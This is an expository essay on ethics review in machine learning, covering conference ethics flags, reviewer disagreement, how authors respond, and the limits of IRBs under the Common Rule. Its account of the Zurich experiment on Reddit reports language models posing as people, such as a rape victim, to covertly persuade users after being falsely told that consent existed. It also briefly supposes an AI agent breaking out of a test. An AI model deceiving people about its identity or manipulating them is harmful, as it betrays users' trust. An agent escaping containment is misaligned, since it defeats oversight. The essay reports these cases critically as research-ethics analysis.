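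Some reviewers in 2021 flagged papers they didn't like, for example because of poorly presented results. This may partly explain why the conference accepted only 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Other possible reasons are that people who write weak papers are also careless with data, and that the flag itself counts against a paper. Reviewers who raise ethics concerns aren't always hostile to the paper. In one ICLR case that Nishi and colleagues read, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a 6, while those who did not flag it gave it 4 or 5.

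Other reviewers flagged plagiarism, which was a matter for the program chairs. Bengio and colleagues blamed the form, which listed plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue, and thought this would be easy to fix. The 2022 list still included plagiarism, and reviewers flagged 56 papers for research integrity that year.

The fullest account of mistaken flags comes from natural language processing. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for ACL conferences, requires reviewers and action editors, who handle the papers, to give a reason for every flag. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) write in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that in "a huge majority" of cases they left the field empty or entered something like "None" or "No ethical concerns". Those who wrote "No ethical concerns" had presumably misread the form.

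Reviewers also flagged papers for lacking an ethics section, which is optional there. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, made that section compulsory for 2025. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected more than 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing.

Alikhani and Prabhakaran list several kinds of paper that reviewers wrongly assume always need an ethics review:

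- papers about data
- papers that used human annotators
- datasets on sensitive topics such as misinformation
- work in areas like medicine, law and education
- papers about ethics itself

Reviewers are expected to point to something specific when they flag a paper. Hiring annotators is normal, for instance, but exploiting them or showing them traumatic material without safeguards may justify a flag.

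They also discourage flagging a paper only for copyright, consent or lack of transparency, because a reviewer who has found such a problem can tell the authors to fix it. NeurIPS has boxes for these concerns, so the same tick can be a mistake at one conference and correct at another, and comparing their false positive rates makes little sense.

The general standard is that a paper needs an ethics review if it poses "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. This keeps the number of reviews manageable. It also means that a practice stops being a reason for review once enough researchers have adopted it, however harmful it is.

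### When ethics reviewers disagree

Whether a flag is false depends on who judges it. For 61% of the 2021 papers with two ethics reviews, at least one ethics reviewer ticked a box to say there was no ethical issue. The other reviewer agreed in 58% of those cases and saw an issue in 42%. These figures imply that both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the papers, disagreed on 26%, and both saw an issue in 39%.

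The ethics reviewers agreed on 74% of the papers. If they had ticked the box just as often but at random, they would have agreed on about half. Their agreement was therefore clearly better than chance, but not high enough for authors to count on the same verdict from a different reviewer. Part of the disagreement must come from the selection of papers, all of which had already made a technical reviewer uneasy. Agreement would be much higher in a sample that included plainly harmless work.

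The ethics reviewers also had to say whether the authors had acknowledged the issue, and they disagreed on 35% of the papers. The form may have caused some of this disagreement. For 82% of the papers, at least one ethics reviewer said that the authors had not acknowledged the issue, but for 35%, both had found no issue. So for at least 17% of the papers, at least one reviewer faulted the authors for failing to acknowledge an issue that neither reviewer had found.

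The ACL chairs read the flagged papers before choosing which to send for ethics review, and far fewer of those they sent turned out to have no issue. They selected 75 papers, planned to assign each to one ethics reviewer and one chair, and reported outcomes for 56. One had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major issues, and the committee recommended rejecting four. However, because chairs helped both select and review the papers, the low number without issues may partly reflect chairs agreeing with their own earlier judgments.

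### Two committees, the same papers

At NeurIPS in 2021, technical reviewers rarely agreed on what to flag. Of the flagged papers, 97% had a flag from only one reviewer, and only 8 of all 9,122 papers had flags from more than one. Reviewers may have disagreed less than this, because a reviewer who sees a colleague's flag has no need to add another.

An experiment that year avoids this problem. The program chairs picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees, without telling the committees. When the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers were still in the running. One committee had flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. (There was a different pair of committees for each paper, so "one committee" here means all the first committees taken together.)

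If the committees had flagged papers at random, we would expect about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882) to be on both lists. Three or more would appear on both by chance only about one time in fifty, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time.

Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the committees' other decisions were also inconsistent. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Papers chosen for talks and other special recognition are a closer comparison, because they are about as rare as flagged papers. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, and again they agreed on 3. Ethics flags were thus about as hard to reproduce as choices of the conference's best papers.

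The overlap can also be used to estimate how many papers both committees missed. Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then catching a second batch. If 3 of the 22 fish in the second batch carry a mark, then the first catch was probably about 3/22 of all the fish. Ecologists call this capture-recapture. Here the first catch was 23 papers, which gives:

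23 × 22 / 3 ≈ 169 papers

That would be 19% of the 882. The two committees together flagged 42 different papers, so about 127 would have slipped past both.

This assumes that every flag was right. If 35% were false, as the ethics reviews suggest, the committees correctly flagged about 15 and 14.3 papers. Two committees are unlikely to make the same mistake about the same paper, so we can assume that all 3 shared flags were real:

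14.95 × 14.3 / 3 ≈ 71 papers

This is 8% of the 882, of which each committee would have found about a fifth.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Both depend on only 3 shared papers, and the first would have been 253 with 2 shared papers or 127 with 4. Given the chance variation in so small a count, the first estimate could be anywhere from about 60 to 800. The second also uses a 35% figure that comes from all the papers with two ethics reviews, rather than from the papers in the experiment. It would rise from 71 to 107 if one of the shared flags was false.

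Capture-recapture also assumes that every paper is equally likely to be flagged. Some papers, like one on recognising faces in a crowd, are much more likely to be flagged than others. These papers turn up on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A problem that no technical reviewer would recognise can't be on either list, so the estimate leaves it out. The figures therefore estimate how many papers reviewers of this kind might flag, which may be quite different from how many carry a serious risk.

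Both versions suggest that whether a paper with an ethical issue reached an ethics reviewer at NeurIPS in 2021 depended largely on who happened to read it. In the first version, each committee caught about 14% of the papers that should have been flagged, and in the second, about 21%.

### Searching for what reviewers missed

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) accepts that technical reviewers will miss some papers that need an ethics review, and notes that these reviewers may be unqualified to judge or unwilling to take the time. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers and found that a lack of ethics education in the security research community was a major obstacle. Technical and ethics reviewers at NeurIPS told the 2022 chairs that they needed clearer guidance on what the flag was for.

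The organisers' other remedy is to search the submissions for papers that reviewers missed. The late search in 2021 that found unflagged papers on face generation also covered voice generation, surveillance and the names of withdrawn datasets such as Tiny Images. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs run such searches early and send the papers they find straight to ethics review. In 2022, the chairs searched for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" and again found papers with clear ethical issues that no reviewer had flagged. They also published a list of withdrawn datasets so that authors and reviewers could check for themselves. The organisers did not report how many papers the searches found in either year, so the results can't be used to check the estimates above.

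Searches work best when specific words in a paper reveal the problem. For example, authors who use a dataset have to name it. Automated scripts also helped ICLR find plagiarism and papers submitted to two conferences at once among more than 7,000 submissions in 2024. But a search for "surveillance" misses a tracking method described only as "re-identification", and it also returns papers on protecting people from surveillance, so someone still has to read the results. The organisers chose their search terms from topics that had caused trouble in earlier years, so the searches will miss a new kind of risk at least the first time it appears.

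## Does an ethics flag change the research?

A conference can force authors to change their work by refusing to publish it otherwise. NeurIPS, ICLR and others have done this to a handful of papers a year. In most other cases, the authors received advice and decided whether to follow it.

### Decisions on ethical grounds

NeurIPS used this power most freely in its 2020 pilot. According to the organisers' account, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions such as rewriting the broader-impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. The blogger objected that outsiders couldn't see the criteria behind the four rejections, and worried that a conference might start rejecting papers because it dislikes their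 questions or results.

Accounts differ on whether NeurIPS could reject papers for ethical reasons in 2020. Liu and colleagues write that this became possible only in 2021. But the 2020 call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, allowed it regardless of a paper's scientific quality. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reports four such rejections. Liu and colleagues may have been thinking of the narrower rule that nobody could reject a paper solely for its broader-impact statement.

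Later rounds produced few decisions of this kind. The table includes NAACL, the North American conference on language processing.

| Conference | Papers examined | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 flagged | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 flagged, 31 with confirmed issues | Ethics chairs recommended this or rejection for 4 | Final decisions not reported |
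| NAACL 2021 | 113 sent to ethics reviewers | 7, of which 6 were later accepted | Ethics chairs recommended 4; final decisions not reported |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 flagged | 5 | None reported |

The share of flagged papers accepted with conditions fell less sharply from 2020 to 2021 than it seems, because the 2020 pilot covered only papers with a good chance of acceptance. In 2020, at most nine flagged papers were accepted, seven of them with conditions. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of its 265 flagged papers, or about 42, roughly one in five of them with conditions.

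The one main-track rejection of 2021 shows the limits of these conditions. Bengio and colleagues explain that the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. The conference can therefore only set conditions that a team can meet in a few weeks. If a paper needs more work, the conference has to reject it and then has no further say over the research.

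In the 2022 datasets track, the ethics chairs classed two of the 31 confirmed issues as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe. According to Luccioni and colleagues, they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the four severe ones, so a "serious" issue did not normally put publication at risk. For 2026, NeurIPS still describes rejections on ethical grounds as rare, and says that in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

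Even binding conditions often concern the text of the paper. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports that most of the conference's conditions required authors to clarify how they had handled human subjects, what an IRB had approved, and whether their data collection complied with websites' terms of service. Meeting such a condition improves the record of the research without changing how it was done.

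Some security conferences have published a contested paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed valued the statement as a warning to others, but some thought that publishing the paper at all set a bad precedent. One pointed out that preprints circulate without the statement.

### A paper that lost its police data

NeurIPS published the reviews of *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, a paper it accepted conditionally in 2020. The paper presents ways to train a classifier that treats groups equally even when the data on who belongs to which group contain errors. It tests these methods partly on records of searches by the Boston police.

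In the published reviews, a technical reviewer objected that the experiment amounted to using past police searches of similar people to predict whether police should search someone. The data also seemed to record an officer's impression of each person's race, which the authors treated as the person's actual race. Other researchers would probably reuse the experiment to compare their own methods, so the mistake could spread. The reviewer gave the paper a 5 and recommended rejection, but said it would be an easy accept without the problems in the experiments.

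The two ethics reviewers split, one voting to accept and the other to reject. The conference's communications chair had told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*), but one vote to reject did not block this paper. The area chair told the authors to remove the Boston data and let them propose a substitute, and the program chairs checked the final version before accepting it.

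The final version uses American census data on income and Taiwanese data on credit card defaults. The review thus changed the experiments and kept a dubious benchmark out of the published paper. The basic approach stayed the same, which is reasonable because the ethical objections concerned its application to policing.

The broader-impact statement is harder to interpret. One ethics reviewer had drafted two sentences as a possible opening, and the published statement begins with nearly the same two, minus a phrase about "considerable background social injustice". The authors then discuss who should choose the fairness criteria and how to define the groups. Someone who read only the finished paper would credit them with the opening as well.

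### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues analysed 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021, including every accepted paper that had gone through ethics review. Reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in 64 of the reviews (67%) and removing something in only 6 (6%). The material they wanted removed included experiments that predicted how attractive people are, an example of an attack, and the withdrawn dataset Tiny Images.

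Liu and colleagues also distinguish between identifying a problem and reducing it. In 49 reviews (51%), ethics reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss an issue. One reviewer told the authors that they didn't have to "fix" the concerns as long as they could explain how these affected the value of their model. Reviewers asked for steps to reduce harm in only 26 reviews (27%), and some of those requests were modest. One reviewer wrote that a paper demonstrating a privacy attack should ideally include a defence, but would have accepted a fuller discussion of possible defences.

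In 14 reviews (15%), the reviewer said that the problem belonged to a whole subfield. Some saw this as a reason to let the paper through. One argued that a single team should not be held responsible for using two questionable but well-established image datasets. Others said that the authors still had to engage with the problem. Authors had used the more lenient argument in their own impact statements, and when reviewers accept it too, each paper can pass because the others did.

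Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews submitted in 2021, or 31%. In Liu and colleagues' sample, which consists mostly of accepted papers, authors replied to 56 of 96, or 58%. The reply rate for the remaining reviews was therefore about 24%, although the two counts may treat joint replies differently. The gap probably arose because authors could already see their technical scores when the ethics reviews arrived, and those with poor scores had little to gain from replying.

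In all 56 cases, the authors were open to at least some of the suggestions. Many also defended themselves by pointing to benefits (15), correcting the reviewer (11) or saying that they did not intend their work for certain uses (12). One team agreed to replace Tiny Images and said it had used the dataset "simply because" an earlier ICLR paper had. Changing the data used in one paper may therefore affect later papers.

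Liu and colleagues studied what authors promised but did not compare the promises with the final papers. The conference checked only the papers it had accepted conditionally. For about four in five of the flagged papers it accepted, nobody had to verify that the authors had kept their promises.

### Following rejected papers to their next version

The best evidence on what authors do without such a check comes from Nishi and colleagues, who looked for flagged ICLR papers that later reappeared in public. They found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

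Because a team may change a paper's title, abstract and even author list before resubmitting it, the researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and key terms from the abstract. The search produced 6,618 candidates, which they ranked by similarity and cut to 601. They then read each pair of papers and kept the 446 pairs they judged to be the same project.

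For each of the 446, they located the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and assigned the pair to one of five categories. Changes in procedures covered consent, oversight, data access and release. Changes in methods covered the data, model, evaluation and experimental design. A change counted as rhetorical if the authors had revised only their claims, limitations section or discussion of harms.

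| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None observed | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors left the research unchanged in 370 cases (83%) and changed it in 76 (17%). The changes included removing identifying details from data, obtaining consent or IRB review, adding safety evaluations and restricting access to the data. Nishi and colleagues do not break the results down by type of concern, so we cannot tell whether authors responded more to flags about misuse than to flags about consent.

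The four researchers who did the coding met regularly to keep their judgments consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed before discussion. They must sometimes have found it hard to tell a change in rhetoric from a change in the research. For example, an author who adds a paragraph about IRB approval may have just obtained it or may have had it all along.

### Promises made in the rebuttal

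To find out why so few authors changed their research, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different situations. The authors seemed to have changed the research in 11 papers, had not changed it in 8, and had already been following the practice in question in 6. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, then left the concession out of the next version. The researchers do not say how many of the 25 papers followed this pattern.

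They attribute this to incentives. During the discussion period, a reviewer can still raise the score, so authors have a reason to be accommodating. After a rejection, that reviewer has no more influence, and the next conference will assign new reviewers. They may well miss the problem, since reviewers rarely agree on which papers to flag. NeurIPS also tells its reviewers not to search for a paper's earlier reviews, because they might discover who wrote it. Conferences can also disagree with each other. One of the security researchers in Hantke and colleagues' study knew of a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

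Authors may have had more pressing problems to fix than the ethics concern. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics. ICLR reports that in 2023 it rejected flagged papers on technical grounds, so authors who wanted to be accepted next time had good reason to address the technical objections first. Some authors also disputed the ethics concern in their rebuttals, describing it as a difference between disciplines, and may never have intended to do more than reply politely.

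The interviews offer limited support for the incentive explanation. Three of the 25 invited researchers agreed to talk. One described the revisions as mostly extra tables and metrics, and thought that peer review served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results mostly unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. These remarks fit the idea that authors treat reviews as an obstacle to publication. But they are about peer review in general, so they don't show that authors take ethical criticism less seriously than other criticism.

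The remaining interviewee does not fit the pattern neatly. This researcher called peer review "an editorial process" and the main criticism a matter of presentation, but the team had removed the disputed part completely and recruited 5,000 participants to annotate the data again. That new research went well beyond presentation, although the interviewee did not make clear whether the ethics flag had prompted it.

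### How much the 17% can bear

Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors change what they publish more readily than what they study or build. The figures support this for the papers in the sample, but the sample leaves out many of the papers that a flag could have affected.

The figure excludes the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. ICLR presumably accepted these, and it could insist on changes only to accepted papers. Including them might not raise the figure much, since ICLR set conditions for just five papers in 2023. But authors close to acceptance may also have made changes voluntarily.

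It also excludes the 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers with no match. As Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, some teams may have dropped a project because of the flag, which would be the largest effect. Others may not have published yet, since 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers date from the 2026 conference and their authors had less than a year to release a new version. The matching also probably tended to miss the projects that changed most, because it relied on similar titles and abstracts, and a team that switches to a different application or dataset is likely to rewrite both.

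Some of the flags were mistaken, and a mistaken flag calls for no change. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35% of papers. If the same share of ICLR's flags were mistaken, only about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem. If all 76 changes were to those papers, authors changed the research in 26% of the cases that called for a response. This estimate is rough, because ICLR's reviewers may have been more or less accurate than those at NeurIPS.

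Many of these authors may also never have received an ethics review. In 2023, ICLR gave priority to flagged papers with higher scores, so its ethics committee may often have skipped papers that the conference later rejected. Their authors would have seen a ticked box and perhaps a sentence or two from a technical reviewer. At ICLR in 2025, many flags came with no details, according to a summary on the forum CSPaper. If ICLR worked in much the same way in other years, the study mostly measures how authors respond to a technical reviewer's remark. Authors who had received two full ethics reviews, as many did at NeurIPS in 2021, might have responded differently.

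At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers mostly asked for further discussion. If ICLR's reviewers asked for similar things, many of the 153 rhetorical changes were all that reviewers had asked for. Counting rhetorical changes as responses, 229 of the 446 teams (51%) responded in some way. But if most reviewers ask only for more discussion, few flags could change the research even if every author complied.

A comparison with other criticism would help most. Nishi and colleagues could have coded what authors did about the technical objections in the same reviews, but they did not. If authors had acted on half of those objections, 17% would suggest that they disregard ethics in particular, whereas if they had acted on a fifth, it would suggest that rejected authors change little whatever the complaint. We also don't know how many of the 76 teams would have made the same changes without a flag. Unflagged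 papers on similar topics would give some idea, since their authors also add safety evaluations and remove identifiers between versions.

Most of these problems suggest that 17% underestimates how often a justified flag leads to a change, though counting changes that would have happened anyway inflates the figure. Only a very large correction would show that flags usually redirect research.

### Review as education

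The organisers could reply that they never tried to redirect the papers under review. The aim at NeurIPS in 2021 was to be "educational, not prohibitive", and Luccioni and colleagues write that the 2022 reviews were not meant to punish or exclude anyone. The ethics chairs at NAACL also called their goals pedagogical and, like NeurIPS in 2021, obtained ethics reviews even for papers with low scores.

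On this view, the effect should appear in an author's next project. Some faults can't be fixed once a paper is written. The NAACL chairs give the example of data collected in violation of people's privacy, which no ethics section can correct. A team that has made this mistake can only do better next time, and Nishi and colleagues would not record that improvement.

The reply is less convincing for faults that authors could still have corrected. Removing identifiers from a dataset or restricting access to it takes little time compared with running a study. If authors agree in a rebuttal to make such a change and then don't, they probably didn't learn much from the exchange.

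Education and punishment may also overlap more than the NeurIPS organisers suggest. A conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that rejection is "a learning experience", because it shows researchers that they overlooked something. Another said that people inclined to act unethically have no incentive to stop if no conference rejects papers for it. But NeurIPS keeps the reviews of most rejected papers private, which spares their authors embarrassment but keeps other researchers from learning from them.

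The organisers have offered little evidence that authors learn from the review. The chairs of the 2023 ethics review at NeurIPS were encouraged that the share of flagged papers in the datasets track had fallen. However, submissions to that track had more than doubled in a year, so the mix of papers may have changed, and the rate would also have fallen if reviewers had grown tired of flagging. Luccioni and colleagues mention that the NeurIPS process influenced other institutions, with Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford citing it as an impetus for setting up reviews of their own projects.

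One security researcher told Hantke and colleagues that writing a conference's compulsory ethics section had prompted more thought about ethics than submitting to any other conference had, and now uses those reflections as a baseline for new papers. But two junior researchers said they copied such sections from other papers or had a language model write them.

To test whether ethics review educates researchers, a study would have to follow authors instead of papers. It could check whether researchers who received an ethics review later paid annotators properly, obtained consent or limited access to risky models more often than similar researchers who had not. Flagged authors differ from others, for instance because they work on more sensitive topics, so a fair comparison needs some randomness. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees suggested sending a random sample of papers to ethics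 review, to catch what technical reviewers miss. A study could then compare researchers whose papers were drawn with those whose papers were not.

An easier test would use the list of withdrawn datasets that NeurIPS published in 2022. The organisers already search submissions for the names of these datasets, so they could count how many authors still use one each year. If authors learn from ethics reviews, those who were once warned about a dataset should use withdrawn datasets less often than other authors.

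## What do institutional review boards cover, and what do they leave out?

Unlike a conference, an IRB can stop a study before anyone collects data. But much of machine learning research involves no human subjects under the legal definition, so boards have no power over it.

### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service watched syphilis run its course in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. They did not tell the men their diagnosis, and they withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. After the press exposed the study, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to identify ethical principles for research on people. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) named respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Roughly, these mean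 that people should decide for themselves whether to take part, that researchers should keep harm low and justify what remains by the benefits, and that one group should not bear the burdens of research that benefits another.

Federal agencies turned these principles into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, in 1991 and revised it in 2017. Its definition of a human subject is older; the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* dates nearly the present wording to January 1981, before anyone could download a million photographs. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so it mostly doesn't cover machine learning research that companies fund themselves.

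### Three tests

A project needs a board's approval if it counts as research, involves a human subject and isn't exempt. The definitions here follow the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the US health department's copy of the regulation.

Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Some developers argue that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm doesn't meet this definition. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advised the US health secretary on research ethics, accepted this argument only for an algorithm that nobody will ever apply beyond the original data. The argument therefore wouldn't apply to most models people want to build.

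A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or changing their surroundings for the study. They are also a human subject if the researcher obtains, uses, analyses or generates private information that can readily be linked to them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could expect it to stay confidential, as with a medical record.

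The Common Rule exempts eight categories of research, including surveys that don't record who answered, brief and harmless experiments on adults who agreed beforehand, and new uses of publicly available identifiable information.

### Photographs, forum users and a model trained on text

These tests settle most of the legal question about the imagined face generator. The team never contacts the people in its portraits, so those people would be subjects only if their photographs were private information, and a picture on an open web page is hardly private. Even if a board considered it private, the exemption for publicly available information would still apply. The team does interact with the crowd workers who rate the faces, but if nobody records the workers' identities, a board may treat their ratings as an exempt survey.

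SACHRP asked whether scraped images of faces are "about" the people they show. It advised against making boards answer that for every project, because the extra step would complicate decisions on exemptions. It worried more that the exemptions predate mass data collection. People now have to share a lot of data to take part in ordinary life online, and someone who combines several datasets can often identify people who would be anonymous in each one alone. The committee concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". It also expected little protection from boards that did review such a project, since they would probably class it as low-risk and waive consent.

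A board would have to review a covert persuasion experiment on forum users. Replying to someone's post to see whether they change their mind is an interaction, so the users are human subjects. The exemption for harmless experiments doesn't apply, because the users haven't agreed to take part. If researchers deceive people about a study, the exemption also requires that those people agreed in advance to be misled.

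A language model trained only on books by long-dead authors has no human subjects, because the definition of a human subject covers only living people. Most models also learn from web pages containing identifiable posts by living people, but the exemption for public information usually covers those. However, the revised definition also includes people about whom researchers *generate* identifiable private information, which arguably applies to a stranger whose illness a model infers from harmless posts.

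Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain that institutional review boards (IRBs) like the one at Stanford, where they work, don't count a project as human subjects research if it studies an algorithm rather than human behaviour. A team could therefore train a model that gives real help with a biological weapon without any IRB review. If the team then recruited novices to test how much the model helped them, a board would review how the team treated the novices.

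### The clause on long-range effects

When a project does reach a review board, the board must find the risks to subjects reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge. But under the regulation HHS reproduces, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

One reason for the clause is that such effects are speculative. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. The study could directly stigmatise the families, and a board should consider that. It might also one day lead politicians to force such families into something like a boot camp, but SACHRP would leave that out of the review because it depends on a long chain of other people's decisions.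 Researchers also complain of "mission creep", since universities have already given boards other tasks, such as checking financial conflicts of interest.

The example of public policy suggests another reason. A board that could weigh political consequences could block a study of policing or welfare because its members disliked the policies the findings might lead to. A blogger raised the same fear about conferences after the NeurIPS rejections of 2020.

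The main objection to the clause is that it lets a board count the value of new knowledge to society as a benefit, but not count the damage people might do with that knowledge as a risk. For the face generator, a board could consider better film effects but would have to ignore impersonation. SACHRP observed that AI research benefits from this imbalance because its most important harms fall on groups rather than individual participants. It expected most boards to conclude that the clause also stops them from protecting groups against profiling or entrenched bias.

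The Tuskegee study harmed people who were not its subjects. From 1975, the US government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis through the men. SACHRP cited these cases when it recommended that boards consider harm to outsiders if the harm is more than minimal and follows directly from the research, but it kept the long-range clause as a useful boundary. Australia's national guidelines go further for studies of animal-to-human transplants, requiring ethics committees to consider the risk to the public, including a possible catastrophe if an animal infection spread. So ethics committees can be asked to consider an improbable disaster, at least when the experiment itself could cause it.

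The clause applies to remote harm but not to direct harm, which divides hazardous research oddly. It would apply if someone used a published method to design a toxin, but not if an AI agent broke out of a test and damaged strangers' computers, because the experiment would have caused that damage directly. However, the agent test would probably have no human subjects, so no board would review it anyway.

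SACHRP asked the health secretary for formal guidance on group harms and for a clearer distinction between public and private information. HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee* page.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In Switzerland, the Human Research Act covers studies that aim to learn about human diseases or about the structure and function of the body. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers applying to a faculty ethics committee, explains that a study's aim, not its methods, determines whether the Act applies. A study of political persuasion would therefore normally fall outside the Act, however it treats people. In the United States, the same study would need a board's approval if federal money paid for it.

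Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the university ran such a study on Reddit, as Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) recounts. They had language models write replies on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

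The team randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. In the third, the team used a model trained on comments that had previously changed minds on the forum. A prompt falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, as The Decoder points out in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The Decoder puts the number of comments at 1,783.

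A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024. In the Washington Post, Ho (2025) quotes the university describing it as a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values, with four studies, one of which would place chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study exceptionally challenging. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). This advice was not legally binding.

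The researchers didn't tell the forum's users about the study, and they broke the forum's rule against AI-written comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators also complained that the team had switched from the value-based arguments in its original plan to personalised ones without going back to the committee. Under the Common Rule, researchers need the board's approval before making such a change.

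When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university said it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, told her followers that the experiment was among the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and that manipulating people without their consent is not low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, thought the forum had suffered because its members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

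Reddit announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. A data protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users. The ethics committee said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

The committee had identified the main objections before the experiment began but could not make the researchers act on them. Even the power to issue a binding decision might not have been enough. American boards can waive consent for low-risk research that would be impracticable otherwise, and the Common Rule defines minimal risk by comparison with the harms of daily life. People who argue on Reddit encounter liars and bots every day, so an American board might also have found the risk minimal and allowed the study. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, told Horizons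 that participants must be informed about risks even when they are low.

All three recommendations concerned conduct risk. None addressed whether a tested method for changing people's minds would be more useful to propagandists or to the platforms trying to stop them, although the researchers hoped it would help the platforms.

Later work casts some doubt on how much secrecy such research needs. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to an ordinary chatbot, to the same chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The participants at least knew they were using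 a chatbot. The study therefore can't show how people respond to a machine they take for a human, which the Zurich team wanted to know, but it does show that researchers can study hidden persuasion without sending bots into a public forum.

### Boards and conferences compared

| | IRB under the Common Rule | Machine learning conference |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the study starts and before any change to it; at least yearly for riskier studies | After the authors have written the paper |
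| Legal force | Can require changes, refuse approval or suspend a study | Can refuse to publish |
| Reviewers | At least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution | Usually one or two ethics reviewers, matched to the issue where possible |
| What reaches them | Every covered project that meets the three tests | Mostly papers that a technical reviewer has flagged |
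| Scope | Mainly risks to the people studied | Conduct risk and downstream risk |

An IRB can also invite outside experts, who have no vote. But research without human subjects may get its first outside ethics check at a conference. Bernstein and colleagues explain that Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap.

Luccioni and colleagues write that NeurIPS decided in 2022 not to require IRB approval for research involving people because access to boards varies greatly between countries. A strict requirement would have excluded careful researchers who have no board to ask. Without the requirement, though, ethics reviewers have to judge consent and data collection mainly from what the authors tell them.

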